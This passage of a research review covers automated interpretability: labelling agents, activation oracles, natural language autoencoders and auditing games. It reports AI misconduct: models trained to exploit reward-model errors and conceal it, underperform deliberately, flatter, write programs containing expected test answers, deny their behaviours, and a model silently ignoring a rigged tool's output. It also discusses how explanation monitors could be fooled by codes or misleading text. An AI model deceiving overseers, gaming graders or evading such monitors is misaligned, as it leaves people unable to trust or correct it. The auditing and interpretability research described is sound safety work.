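| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 | 758,000 |

DAFI revises its descriptions until they pass these same scores, while the one-shot labels are not revised, so part of its lead on output is unsurprising. The scores have some outside support, since two researchers who rated the connection descriptions for 40 features without seeing DAFI's ratings largely agreed with them (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78). DAFI used about a thousand times as many tokens as Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's single GPT-4o-mini label, so it is better suited to a few important features than to a whole dictionary.

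Among features with reliable descriptions of both their input and their output, 71% had an output that differed in meaning from the input. This is a good reason to intervene on a feature even when its label predicts its activations well.

Parkhamchuk and Payne found no such advantage. They checked the labels that Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, gave to 50 features and judged 19 faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and another seven described the inputs of features that made sense mainly in terms of their outputs. To fix these problems, they built an agent that could write counterexamples, intervene on features and save notes. On 27 features, its labels scored 81.6% on average, compared with 83.8% for Delphi's. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature.

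Experts with similar tools scored even lower, at 67.6%, but more because of the scoring than because of the experts. One wrote that a feature was active on parts of "so far", "thus far" and "to date". That label got 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" got 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the scorer has trouble applying labels with several qualifications, even when the labels are accurate. They also think that many features have no clean one-sentence explanation, which would limit any method's score.

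The agent learned little from some of its tools because using them did not improve its scores. It rarely intervened on features, since a label about outputs does not help with detection or fuzzing. On one feature it tested four theories and then reworded its label 45 times for a gain of 2%. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi. DAFI may have a similar problem. It saves notes on revisions that worked, and these notes raised the share of new features passing all its tests from 58% to 92%, but some of them could be about how to pass the tests.

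### Confirming tests

An agent that tests a unit's label only with texts that should activate the unit will tend to confirm the label. If a feature is active on both "don't stop" and "won't stop" but is labelled "don't stop", every text written from the label will activate it, and the agent will never find out that the label is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues found that such tests favour narrow labels for this reason.

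The problem matters more if developers train on the results. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains an explainer to prefer labels from which it can generate text that activates the feature over labels that only sound plausible. This should reduce made-up labels, but the reward alone does not test whether the feature also activates on text the label leaves out. *NeuronScope* (2026) partly addresses this by separating a neuron's different meanings before several agents revise the description of each. Its labels predicted activations better than one-shot labels did in three open models.

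In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trains a model to write text that activates a given direction as strongly as possible, rather than a label for it. The texts activated 89% of SAE features that the model had not seen in training. For most of the languages and subjects tested, they also worked better than the best matches in 10 million tokens of text. Anyone can check such a text by running the subject model on it once. However, someone still has to interpret the texts, and strongly activating examples give little information about weaker activations.

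Goodfire's neuron paper is more thorough in this respect. Besides detection, simulation and input synthesis (writing text that strongly activates the neuron), Tigges and colleagues use a fourth test, mode classification, which checks whether their agents' descriptions make it possible to tell which of a neuron's modes is active in a given passage. A description of the Colorado neuron that left out its rare tornado mode could still do well on the other three tests, so mode classification is the most likely to reveal the omission. The detection test is easier than DAFI's input test because it uses random text, which is easier to rule out than DAFI's near misses.

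### Searching thousands of features at once

Someone who wants to know which features respond to French has to check every feature in the dictionary, and some will seem to fit by chance. If a dictionary had 16,384 features and none were related to French, about 819 would pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate.

InterpAgent's search agent compares each feature's activations on one group of prompts with its activations on the others, then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. This sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

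p₍ₖ₎ ≤ qk / m

where m is the number of features tested and q is the share of false discoveries one is willing to accept on average. The first k features pass. With 16,384 features and a q of 0.001, a feature that passes alone needs a p-value below about 0.00000006. If 1,000 pass together, the weakest needs only 0.00006.

The correction accounts for chance differences, but a feature can be more active on French text without representing French. For five language families, the search returned 8,353 candidates and a judge model kept only 69, so most of the selection depends on the judge. The agent can also form its own groups by clustering prompts by their activations. It then tests the same activations for differences between clusters, so it would find some differences even if there were no real groups.

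An agent that tries several labels on each feature is more likely to find a useless one that passes by chance. If a useless label has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five independent useless labels passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Across 16,384 features, that would give about 3,700 false successes. The agent can largely avoid this by testing its final label on fresh text and then correcting for the number of features.

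Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran the search on neurons in a small model trained on Python code. In under two minutes, it found two of four neurons that researchers had identified by hand in about a day. One of the neurons it missed is active on both single and double quotation marks. The search had put the two kinds of mark in separate groups, and comparing those groups cannot reveal a neuron that is active on both.

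### From single units to circuits

Even a complete set of correct labels would not explain how a model's parts work together. Automated circuit discovery is a way to find the parts that produce one behaviour, such as choosing the right name at the end of a sentence. In the usual version, a program runs the model on suitable prompts and replaces the signal along one connection with the signal that connection carries on a different prompt. If the output barely changes, the program removes the connection and tests the next one. The remaining connections form the circuit, though its size depends on the cutoff set for how much the output may change.

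Testing connections one at a time is slow in a large model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead traced circuits through MLP neurons using gradients, which estimate the effects of many small changes at once. They found that neurons gave as sparse a description as SAE features.

Such tracing often produces an attribution graph, a map of how features or neurons contributed to each other and to the model's next token on one prompt. The graph can contain hundreds of nodes, and a researcher usually spends one to two hours grouping them into "supernodes" with a shared meaning. Patel, Zhang and Hu automated this step with GPT-5 mini in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026). GPT-5 mini labels each feature from five activating passages and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It groups the 50 most influential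 features, adds the rest in batches, then merges duplicate groups and drops irrelevant ones.

Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated for Gemma 2 2B. They gave a model the description of a supernode and ten passages, and asked it to find the five that activate one of the supernode's features. It got 81.8% right for the human groups, 81.7 to 84.2% for the automated ones and 54.7% for random groups. On a similar test with feature descriptions instead of passages, the model did clearly better with the automated groups than with the human ones. This may partly reflect how many features each method grouped. The wrong answers came from ungrouped features, so the right answer is easier to spot when a method leaves only irrelevant features ungrouped.

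Another test used 100 questions with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to go from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate place in 97 cases and missed it in two. In the remaining case, the graph had no such features. Suppressing the supernode made the right answer less likely and doubling it made the right answer more likely, so the groups affected the model's answers as well as having plausible names.

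An annotated graph costs about $0.05 with 40 to 80 features and $0.60 with about 585, which is cheap enough that researchers can search many graphs for interesting behaviour without knowing what to expect. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for text from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate them, and read the top ten, two of which they considered interesting. In one, the text describes a highway that begins to follow "the North", and the model continues with "Fork". River features were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to name the Flathead River. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead, but it may simply associate "North Fork" with rivers. Intervening on the river features would help to decide between the two explanations.

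The pipeline groups features by their descriptions and ignores their layers, positions in the prompt and connections to each other. That is a serious omission for a method meant to explain a circuit. On arithmetic problems, the groups were too coarse to show known structure.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared an agent that runs experiments with a one-shot version of Claude that received a fixed set of results. They gave the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, the parts of six circuits from earlier research. For each part, it proposed three to five hypotheses at a time and tested them with new prompts and interventions, using about 14 tool calls on average. Claude then grouped the parts by their written descriptions, without further experiments. Overall, the agent and the one-shot version matched the published explanations about equally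 well.

Haklay and colleagues checked the groups without relying on the published answers by swapping weights between pairs of attention heads. If two heads do the same job, a swap should hardly change the model's output. They scored each grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. On a GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", random groups scored −0.28, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and the human experts' groups scored 0.21. The experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21 across five circuits, so even their heads were not much more interchangeable within groups than between them. The agent could still run this test as part of its loop, to experiment on its groups as well as on single parts.

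### What the agent already knows

The GPT-2 circuit is one of the best-known results in the field, and Haklay and colleagues found that Claude could list its attention heads and their functions from memory. Claude had not mentioned that it knew the circuit while analysing it, and mostly did not use the original paper's terms. GPT-5, which judged the answers, had also memorised the circuit. For a less familiar circuit, Claude could guess a similar mechanism from the task alone.

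To test whether Claude was using the experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with randomly shuffled ones. Performance stayed about the same until the shuffled results made up 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. Claude was therefore using the evidence at least in part. Its good performance with fewer shuffled results could be due to memory or to patterns that remained in the mixture.

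The published answers can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in a Pythia model as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. In a check on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that remembered the published answer would have scored higher by repeating it.

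An agent can rely less on memory when it is tested on unpublished circuits or artificial functions like FIND's, but it still has to think of the right hypothesis before testing it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando note that language models tend to write less informative tests for abstract or context-dependent features. If a more capable subject model has features for concepts the agent does not understand, counterexamples may rule out each label the agent proposes without leading it to a better one.

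## Translating a whole activation into text

A large model can use hundreds of thousands of neurons to process a single token, and somebody has to combine their labels. Researchers can instead take the whole list of numbers in the residual stream at one token, feed it into a second language model, and train that model to describe what the list encodes. The second model answers in free text, so it isn't limited to concepts that have their own neuron or dictionary entry, but nobody can trace a phrase in its answer back to a particular part of the activation.

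### Models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by training copies of the subject model further. The oracle's prompt contains the number of a layer, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the activation, v, to the oracle's own residual stream, h, at the placeholder:

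h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The bars stand for length, so the program rescales v to the length of h before adding it. One oracle can therefore read activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations.

Training requires questions with known answers, and Karvonen and colleagues used about a million. In some, the subject model has an instruction such as "talk like a pirate", and the question is about the assistant's tone. Others are yes-or-no questions made from existing datasets, such as whether a film review is favourable. In the largest group, the oracle has to reproduce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activation. Any text can supply these examples, because it already contains the answer. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an eight-billion-weight model and 90 for a 70-billion-weight one.

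Karvonen and colleagues then asked about things that were not in the text. Other researchers had trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, three open models had learned the tastes of 100 invented people, and the prompt gave only a person's name. The oracles got about 14% of the favourite foods, sports and other favourites right, compared with 5% for models without oracle training. The 14% is better than it sounds, because simple classifiers trained on the activations got only 25% right on a similar dataset.

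An oracle can answer correctly without having found the answer in the activation. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *current activation oracles are hard to use*, point out that about 600,000 of the training examples teach the oracle to recover nearby text. If the subject model has just written about modular arithmetic, the oracle can recover those words and answer that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, which a reader could have guessed from the transcript. They call this text inversion.

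To control for it, they gave Qwen3-32B maths problems that were either complete or missing a measurement. They picked out 54 phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in its reasoning about both kinds. Since the words were the same, the oracle could tell the two kinds apart only from the activations. It gave the same answer for both kinds on 53 of the 54 phrases. This counts against the oracle only if the activations at those words record that something is missing. But the oracle also reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing, which is harder to explain that way.

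The oracle also has knowledge that doesn't come from the activation. An oracle made from Qwen3 has Qwen3's knowledge of the Tiananmen Square massacre, which Qwen3 often refuses to discuss or gives false answers about. The oracle revealed censored facts more readily without an activation in the prompt than with one, apparently because oracle training had weakened the censorship. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a conference paper on the same oracles, reports that they confidently made up specifics when pressed for them on other subjects.

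An oracle's guesses can also come from the question. If a researcher asks whether the subject model thinks a user is Russian, "yes" is a plausible answer whatever the activation contains. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording the questions changed scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up story about memorable brand names.

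Better training data helps somewhat. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the subject model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. Switching to these training questions raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance, and all their changes together raised it to 0.44.

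They also suggest a simple filter: ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight agree. On the secret-word task, the original answers were right 47% of the time. The filter kept 19% of the cases, and 94% of those were right. Out of 1,000 cases, a researcher would get about 180 right answers and 10 wrong ones, instead of 470 right and 530 wrong.

### Turning the text back into an activation

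Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and nobody knows the answers for most of what an activation contains. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this problem by turning an activation into text, turning the text back into an activation, and measuring how close the result is to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced NLAs at Anthropic in May 2026, and Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related method. An NLA rebuilds the activation from a few short paragraphs of English, whereas an SAE uses a few dictionary entries.

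An NLA consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets of text describing an activation, with the activation itself inserted in place of one token. It writes an explanation, z, of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only z. It keeps the subject model's layers up to the one the activation came from, reads the explanation, and converts its own state at the last token into a guess at the activation, AR(z). Training tries to minimise

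L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the true activation and E stands for the average over many activations and the explanations written for them. Before any comparison, a program scales every activation to the same length, so the explanation never has to convey how large the activation was.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

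FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and a reconstructor that ignored the explanation could score at most 0.

Plain copies of the subject model are a poor starting point. They have never been given a later-layer activation in place of a word, so the verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with ordinary supervised training, which they call a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five things a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This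 typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what a model might be representing, and the verbalizer starts out by imitating those guesses.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and each earns a reward of

r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

Training then makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like the ones that did better than the rest of the group. A further penalty keeps its writing from drifting too far from the warm-start style. The reconstructor trains at the same time to reproduce the true activations. The FVE rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of training steps and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

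An NLA takes much more computing power than an oracle. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone ran for a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or about 580 GPU-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Reading the activations is also slow. At 500 tokens per explanation, explaining every token of a 500-token page would take 250,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

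### What a good reconstruction leaves open

The loss does not require the explanation to be readable or true. In some early runs without the warm start, the verbalizer drifted into garbled text while the FVE went up, because the reconstructor had learned to decode it. In practice, the warm start and the style penalty prevent this by keeping the text looking like English, but they don't ensure that it is true.

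A verbalizer could also score well by quoting the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that took 12 activations as input reached about 0.8, and its explanations repeated 11 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with about three for an ordinary NLA. At least for a small model, a description of only the most recent words can therefore reach an FVE in the range of Anthropic's NLAs.

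Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the text only has to identify the activation for the reconstructor. They imagine an explanation that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the second half could be false or missing without changing the score. If the second half does affect the reconstruction, the score measures how much closer it brings the reconstruction to the activation, not whether it is true.

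In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves more generally that no reconstruction score, however high, can rule out text that misleads its readers. If a verbalizer always wrote "dog" for "cat" and "cat" for "dog", and its reconstructor had learned to swap them back, every reconstruction would be as good as before, but a person reading the text would mistake each animal for the other. Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which researchers gave an NLA a warm start on implausible claims. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as a standard NLA, although judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

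Some true and useful statements earn no reward. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) shows that the reward cannot improve when extra detail leaves the average of the possible activations unchanged. For example, if a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, learning that it isn't 0 rules out a third of the possibilities. A verbalizer would get no extra reward for mentioning this, because the guess with the lowest expected squared error is still 0.

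These arguments show only that explanations could be wrong despite a high score. The warm start trains the verbalizer to use words in their normal senses, and reinforcement learning may create little pressure to change this. Experiments are needed to test whether it does.

### Tests with known answers, paraphrases and edited text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks in which they knew something the activation ought to contain, such as a user's occupation, and checked whether a grader could recover it from the explanation alone. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, so most of its accuracy was already present after the warm start. The results show that the explanations became more informative. They don't show that an NLA was needed to find the answers,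 because a model that simply read the input would probably do well on all five tasks.

To look for hidden codes, they altered the explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. If the verbalizer were passing information through word choice or the order of the snippets, paraphrasing or shuffling the text should destroy that information. Paraphrasing, shuffling and translating into French all lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered it a lot, as expected when information is removed. The small drops from rewording and shuffling make a code based on exact wording unlikely. However, the test cannot detect an explanation that is clear but false, because a good French translation of it would be false in the same way.

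The reconstructor also makes it possible to test an explanation by intervention. In earlier work, Anthropic researchers had found that Claude plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it already has "rabbit" in mind for the end of the next line before it starts writing that line. The NLA's explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference:

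Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They then added a multiple of Δ to Claude's residual stream at the line break. When the multiple was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and Claude often used "mouse" or "house" as the rhyme instead, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

This worked about half the time. Other attempts produced lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit did not give Claude a coherent new plan. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work located the planning.

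Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the intervention might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for a random odd number, Claude almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and applied the difference, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. Random changes of the same kind had less effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured what Claude believed about the reward.

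Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the added vector works like a new instruction that penalises even numbers. Claude would obey it even if the original explanation had misdescribed Claude's reasons. This reading seems right, and it also applies to the rhyme experiment. Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn words into activations with roughly the intended effect. The evidence that Claude had planned on "rabbit" comes more from the earlier research, which found the plan by other means. The reward experiment is also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

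### Russian replies and a rigged calculator

Anthropic uses NLAs in safety audits of new models. Two cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 show how the explanations can be useful even when readers don't trust every detail.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and Claude replied in Russian. The word does not seem to have caused the switch, because the NLA's explanations were already describing the user as a native Russian speaker before it appeared, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers found the same pattern in transcripts that ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The explanations kept mentioning the language Claude was about to use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

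This looked like something Claude had picked up from faulty training examples. If someone had translated a Russian user's prompt into English but left the response in Russian, a model trained on enough such pairs would learn to detect signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers later found training data of exactly this kind. They had used the NLA to work out what to look for, but their conclusion no longer depended on it.

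In the other case, a user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the explanations, Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's output.

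The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Claude noticed the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone. This conclusion is less certain, because the attribution graph shows where the number came from but not whether Claude intended to mislead the user.

### When explanations make things up

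NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text. In one example from Anthropic's 2026 announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an explanation of the carrot couplet quotes "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. False statements like this remained common throughout training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from explanations and compare them with the text to find out which kinds were more reliable. Claims about general themes were true most often, followed by claims about names, then claims about quotations and similar details. False claims were usually close to the text's subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, one explanation named a chronicle of the right dynasty, but the passage did not mention that chronicle.

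Repetition is another useful sign that a claim is true. When the NLA was run on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true than those that appeared once. Bauer and colleagues suggest a filter for oracles based on the same idea. Repeated claims can still be false, because the same verbalizer writes all the explanations and may make the same mistake each time.

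Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried using the reconstructor to check whether claims were true. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The results were too noisy to settle whether any particular claim was true. Šekrst and Geld add that one would expect this order if the reconstructor responded to how close a claim is to the subject rather than whether it is true.

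All of these checks test claims about the input, because researchers can read it. They have no text to compare with a claim that Claude is planning a rhyme or suspects a test. Claims about the model's reasoning may be more or less reliable than claims about the input, and these results cannot show which. Anthropic recommends reading explanations for their themes and confirming anything important by another method. Šekrst and Geld object that confirmation is easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden goals and deception, which are the main reason for wanting such a tool.

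### Tests on open models

Anthropic has released NLAs for several open models, which has let other researchers test the method. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues report the most favourable results in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They gave four of these NLAs activations that no text had produced. For example, they added the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the one for "man". If the explanation reflects the activation, it should mention a queen.

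Across about 30,000 such analogies, 80 to 87% of explanations named the expected word, and almost none named the removed word. In some cases, one of the added words alone might have been enough to produce the answer. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues kept only the analogies where this never happened, the success rate was still 77 to 82%. This is good evidence that verbalizers respond to what is in the activation, at least for single words. The NLAs also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of their subject models, and reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest. A developer may therefore not have to train a new NLA for each version.

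Denamganaï set a harder test for the NLAs of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each of about 95 conversations, a model wrote short true descriptions of it, then made eight copies of each with one or two details changed. A judge model had to pick out the true one using only the NLA's explanation of an activation near the end of the conversation. The score measures how much the explanation helps:

gain = (A − F) / (1 − F)

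A is how often the judge ranks the true description above a false one, and F is the same rate when the explanation comes from a different conversation. If F is 0.56 and A is 0.615, the gain is about 12%.

That was the gain for Qwen, and for Gemma it was about 25%. The same judge gained 92 to 100% when it could read the conversation. Automated readers of Qwen's explanations did much better when the false descriptions came from different conversations, with gains of up to 74%. The explanations therefore contain enough information to show which conversation an activation came from, but not enough to determine the details. This test is stricter than the use Anthropic itself advises, which is to read for themes over several tokens, because the judge had only one explanation of one activation. The results suggest that the advice is necessary.

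Denamganaï also tested whether explanations could reveal when a model had picked its answer to a multiple-choice question because of a hint, which a transcript cannot settle. Running the model again without the hint identified these cases. A simple classifier could detect them from the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of this information. An activation oracle and a method that reads off likely next words did no better, though the oracle was asked only for a general description of the text and might have done better with a direct question.

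Bazzani and Mossing used a similar hint test when they trained their own NLAs for Qwen3-8B. Mossing works at Anthropic and co-wrote the original paper, so this is not an outside replication. Scores on the test stopped improving early in training, and no change to the method raised them. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's classifier found such information in two other models, so the verbalizer may be leaving it out.

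On other questions, their explanations did contain extra information. Qwen3-8B is poor at guessing a blogger's age, the period of an old book or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. The model apparently represents these facts without being able to report them. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger reader could have replaced the NLA here.

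Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce confabulation by having Claude reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. For a passage about a Korean-language event at Cornell University, the ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the one trained for accuracy described an academic event in a "likely university setting". Adding the reward only for the last 50 of 550 training steps made claims more accurate without much loss of detail, but the NLA became worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

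More of the usual training did not always help either. Every test score rose during the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the explanations became less likely to mention the methods Qwen3-8B might have used on maths problems and gave poorer clues to the age of old books. Developers therefore need tasks with known answers, as well as the reconstruction score, to decide when to stop training.

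## Whether automated tools find what is wrong with a model

A developer auditing a new model does not know what faults it has, so a tool's successes in real audits don't show how much it missed. In an auditing game, researchers train a known fault into a model, and usually train the model to hide it as well. They then ask an auditor to find out what is wrong. The auditor can be a team of people or an auditing agent, an AI agent that can talk to the model and use the tools it is given. Researchers run the game many times with a tool and many times without it, and the difference in success rates measures how much the tool helps.

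*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two games from 2025 with human auditors. In one, three of four teams found a model's hidden motive. In the other, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were underperforming on purpose. An agent can repeat the same game hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts, which people cannot do once they know the answer.

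### A model that exploits its grader

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores answers in place of people. If the reward model has odd preferences, the chatbot can learn to satisfy them. The model in the three-of-four game does this knowingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of it made from Claude Haiku 3.5 to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into text.

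The model's training had two stages. The first included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 preferences all reward models supposedly share, from liking chocolate in recipes to disliking advice to see a doctor. The second taught the model to act on 47 of them while concealing this. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model knows its odd habits exploit errors in reward models. A report that lists many of the habits but misses this root cause loses.

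In earlier experiments, agents could win this game with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but not with one trained on data without the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by training both their NLA and their SAE on generic text. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the original game. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditor's reports. The researchers had adjusted the grading rubric until Opus's grades matched their own on 22 reports.

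Anthropic reports that the auditor found the root cause in 12 to 15% of runs when it had an NLA but no access to the model's training data. Without an NLA, it found the cause in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and read the NLA's explanations, which described this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE did not reliably help, with or without the training data. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

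A success rate of 12 to 15% is more useful if a developer can repeat the audit. With ten independent runs, the chance of at least one success would be 72 to 80%, compared with at most 26% at a rate of 3%. But somebody would still have to recognise the correct report among the ten, most of which would be wrong about the problem.

The researchers also had an advantage that a real auditor would lack. Earlier work had shown which layer to search for a feature about reward-model bias, and they trained the NLA at that layer, just before the model's midpoint. The output of NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular habits but did not mention reward models. An auditor who didn't know the fault would not know which layer to choose, and might have to train several NLAs.

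The NLA also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already had some knowledge of the fictional study. It could have received an activation about chocolate and supplied the rest from its own weights. The failure of the later-layer NLAs counts against this, assuming they started from the same model, because they would have had the same knowledge. The source of the details hardly matters in the game, since either way the NLA reveals what the model has learned, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know why the model gave a particular answer.

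NLAs did not help auditing agents that could search only the first-stage training text, which contained the invented documents. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. Agents that could search the data from both stages did worse, because they assumed that the fault came from the later stage and mostly looked there. NLAs did improve their results. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found in any of these settings. They helped mainly by connecting a habit the agent had already noticed to its cause.

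### Fifty-six models with planted faults

The Haiku game tests one fault in one model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing programs that contain the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on 6,000 chats, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it.

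Many of the models confessed to their behaviours when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to train them not to. The milder method gave the models evasive answers to imitate, and the stricter one also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways to instil them and two ways to suppress confessions produced 56 models.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, was the auditor. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, making 896 investigations per set.

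| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three special prompting methods | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three prompting methods need no access to the model's activations. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of a reply. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. All three methods helped a lot when a second model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results at once, but none helped when the auditor used them unaided.

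User sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation, revealed one behaviour that the other methods mostly missed. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. These models produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because their training chats had contained such users. The auditor then tried claiming to work at different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

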